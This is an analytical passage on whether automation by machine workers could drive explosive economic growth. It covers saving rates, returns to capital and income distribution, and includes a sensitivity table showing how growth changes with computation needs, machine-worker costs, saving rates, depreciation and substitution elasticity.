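Trammell and Korinek use a standard rule in which consumption grows faster the more the return on saving exceeds people's impatience. If machine workers cost $15,000 each and capital depreciated by 19% a year, capital would return about 130% a year. If people were impatient by 2% a year and raised their consumption growth by half a percentage point for each extra point of return, they would save 56% of output. If they raised it by only a quarter of a point, they would save 34%, and output would grow by 32% a year. So if machine workers were that cheap, a saving rate of 20% would probably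 be too low. The rule assumes that people expect these returns to last and that the returns reach savers, which taxes or the fear of losing their property could prevent.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so automation could raise saving by moving income from workers to capital owners. In other models, retired people own most of the capital and spend it, which lowers saving.

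Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when the owners of machines could finance further automation without any saving by workers. If capital receives 42% of income, as it did in American private business in 2023, its owners would have to save 48% of their income to supply a national saving rate of 20%, but only 22% if capital received 90%. Automation could run short of finance while machines are replacing people, because workers' wages and savings may fall before machines earn enough to make up the loss.

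### Which inputs matter most

The table's baseline assumes that a machine worker costs $15,000, saving is 20% and average depreciation is 19%, which together give growth of 11%. The table then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Growth |
|---|---|
| A worker needs a tenth of the computation | 132% |
| A worker needs ten times the computation | none |
| Machine workers cost half as much | 30% |
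| Machine workers cost twice as much | none |
| People save 40% | 41% |
| People save 10% | none |
| Machine workers wear out half as fast | 20% |
| Investment takes two years to adjust | 7% |
| Elasticity between workers and equipment is 0.5 | about 3% |

The amount of computation matters most because it is by far the least certain. Epoch AI's range for the number of OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750, while plausible saving rates differ by a factor of two or three. How productive machine workers can be with little equipment matters second most, since an ordinary estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two would lower growth to about today's rate.

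Without better technology, the economy could grow 30% a year only if several of these assumptions were favourable. That rate would be much easier to reach if computing kept getting cheaper. A tenfold fall in the cost of a machine worker, including its body if it needs one, would raise the growth rate before depreciation fivefold.
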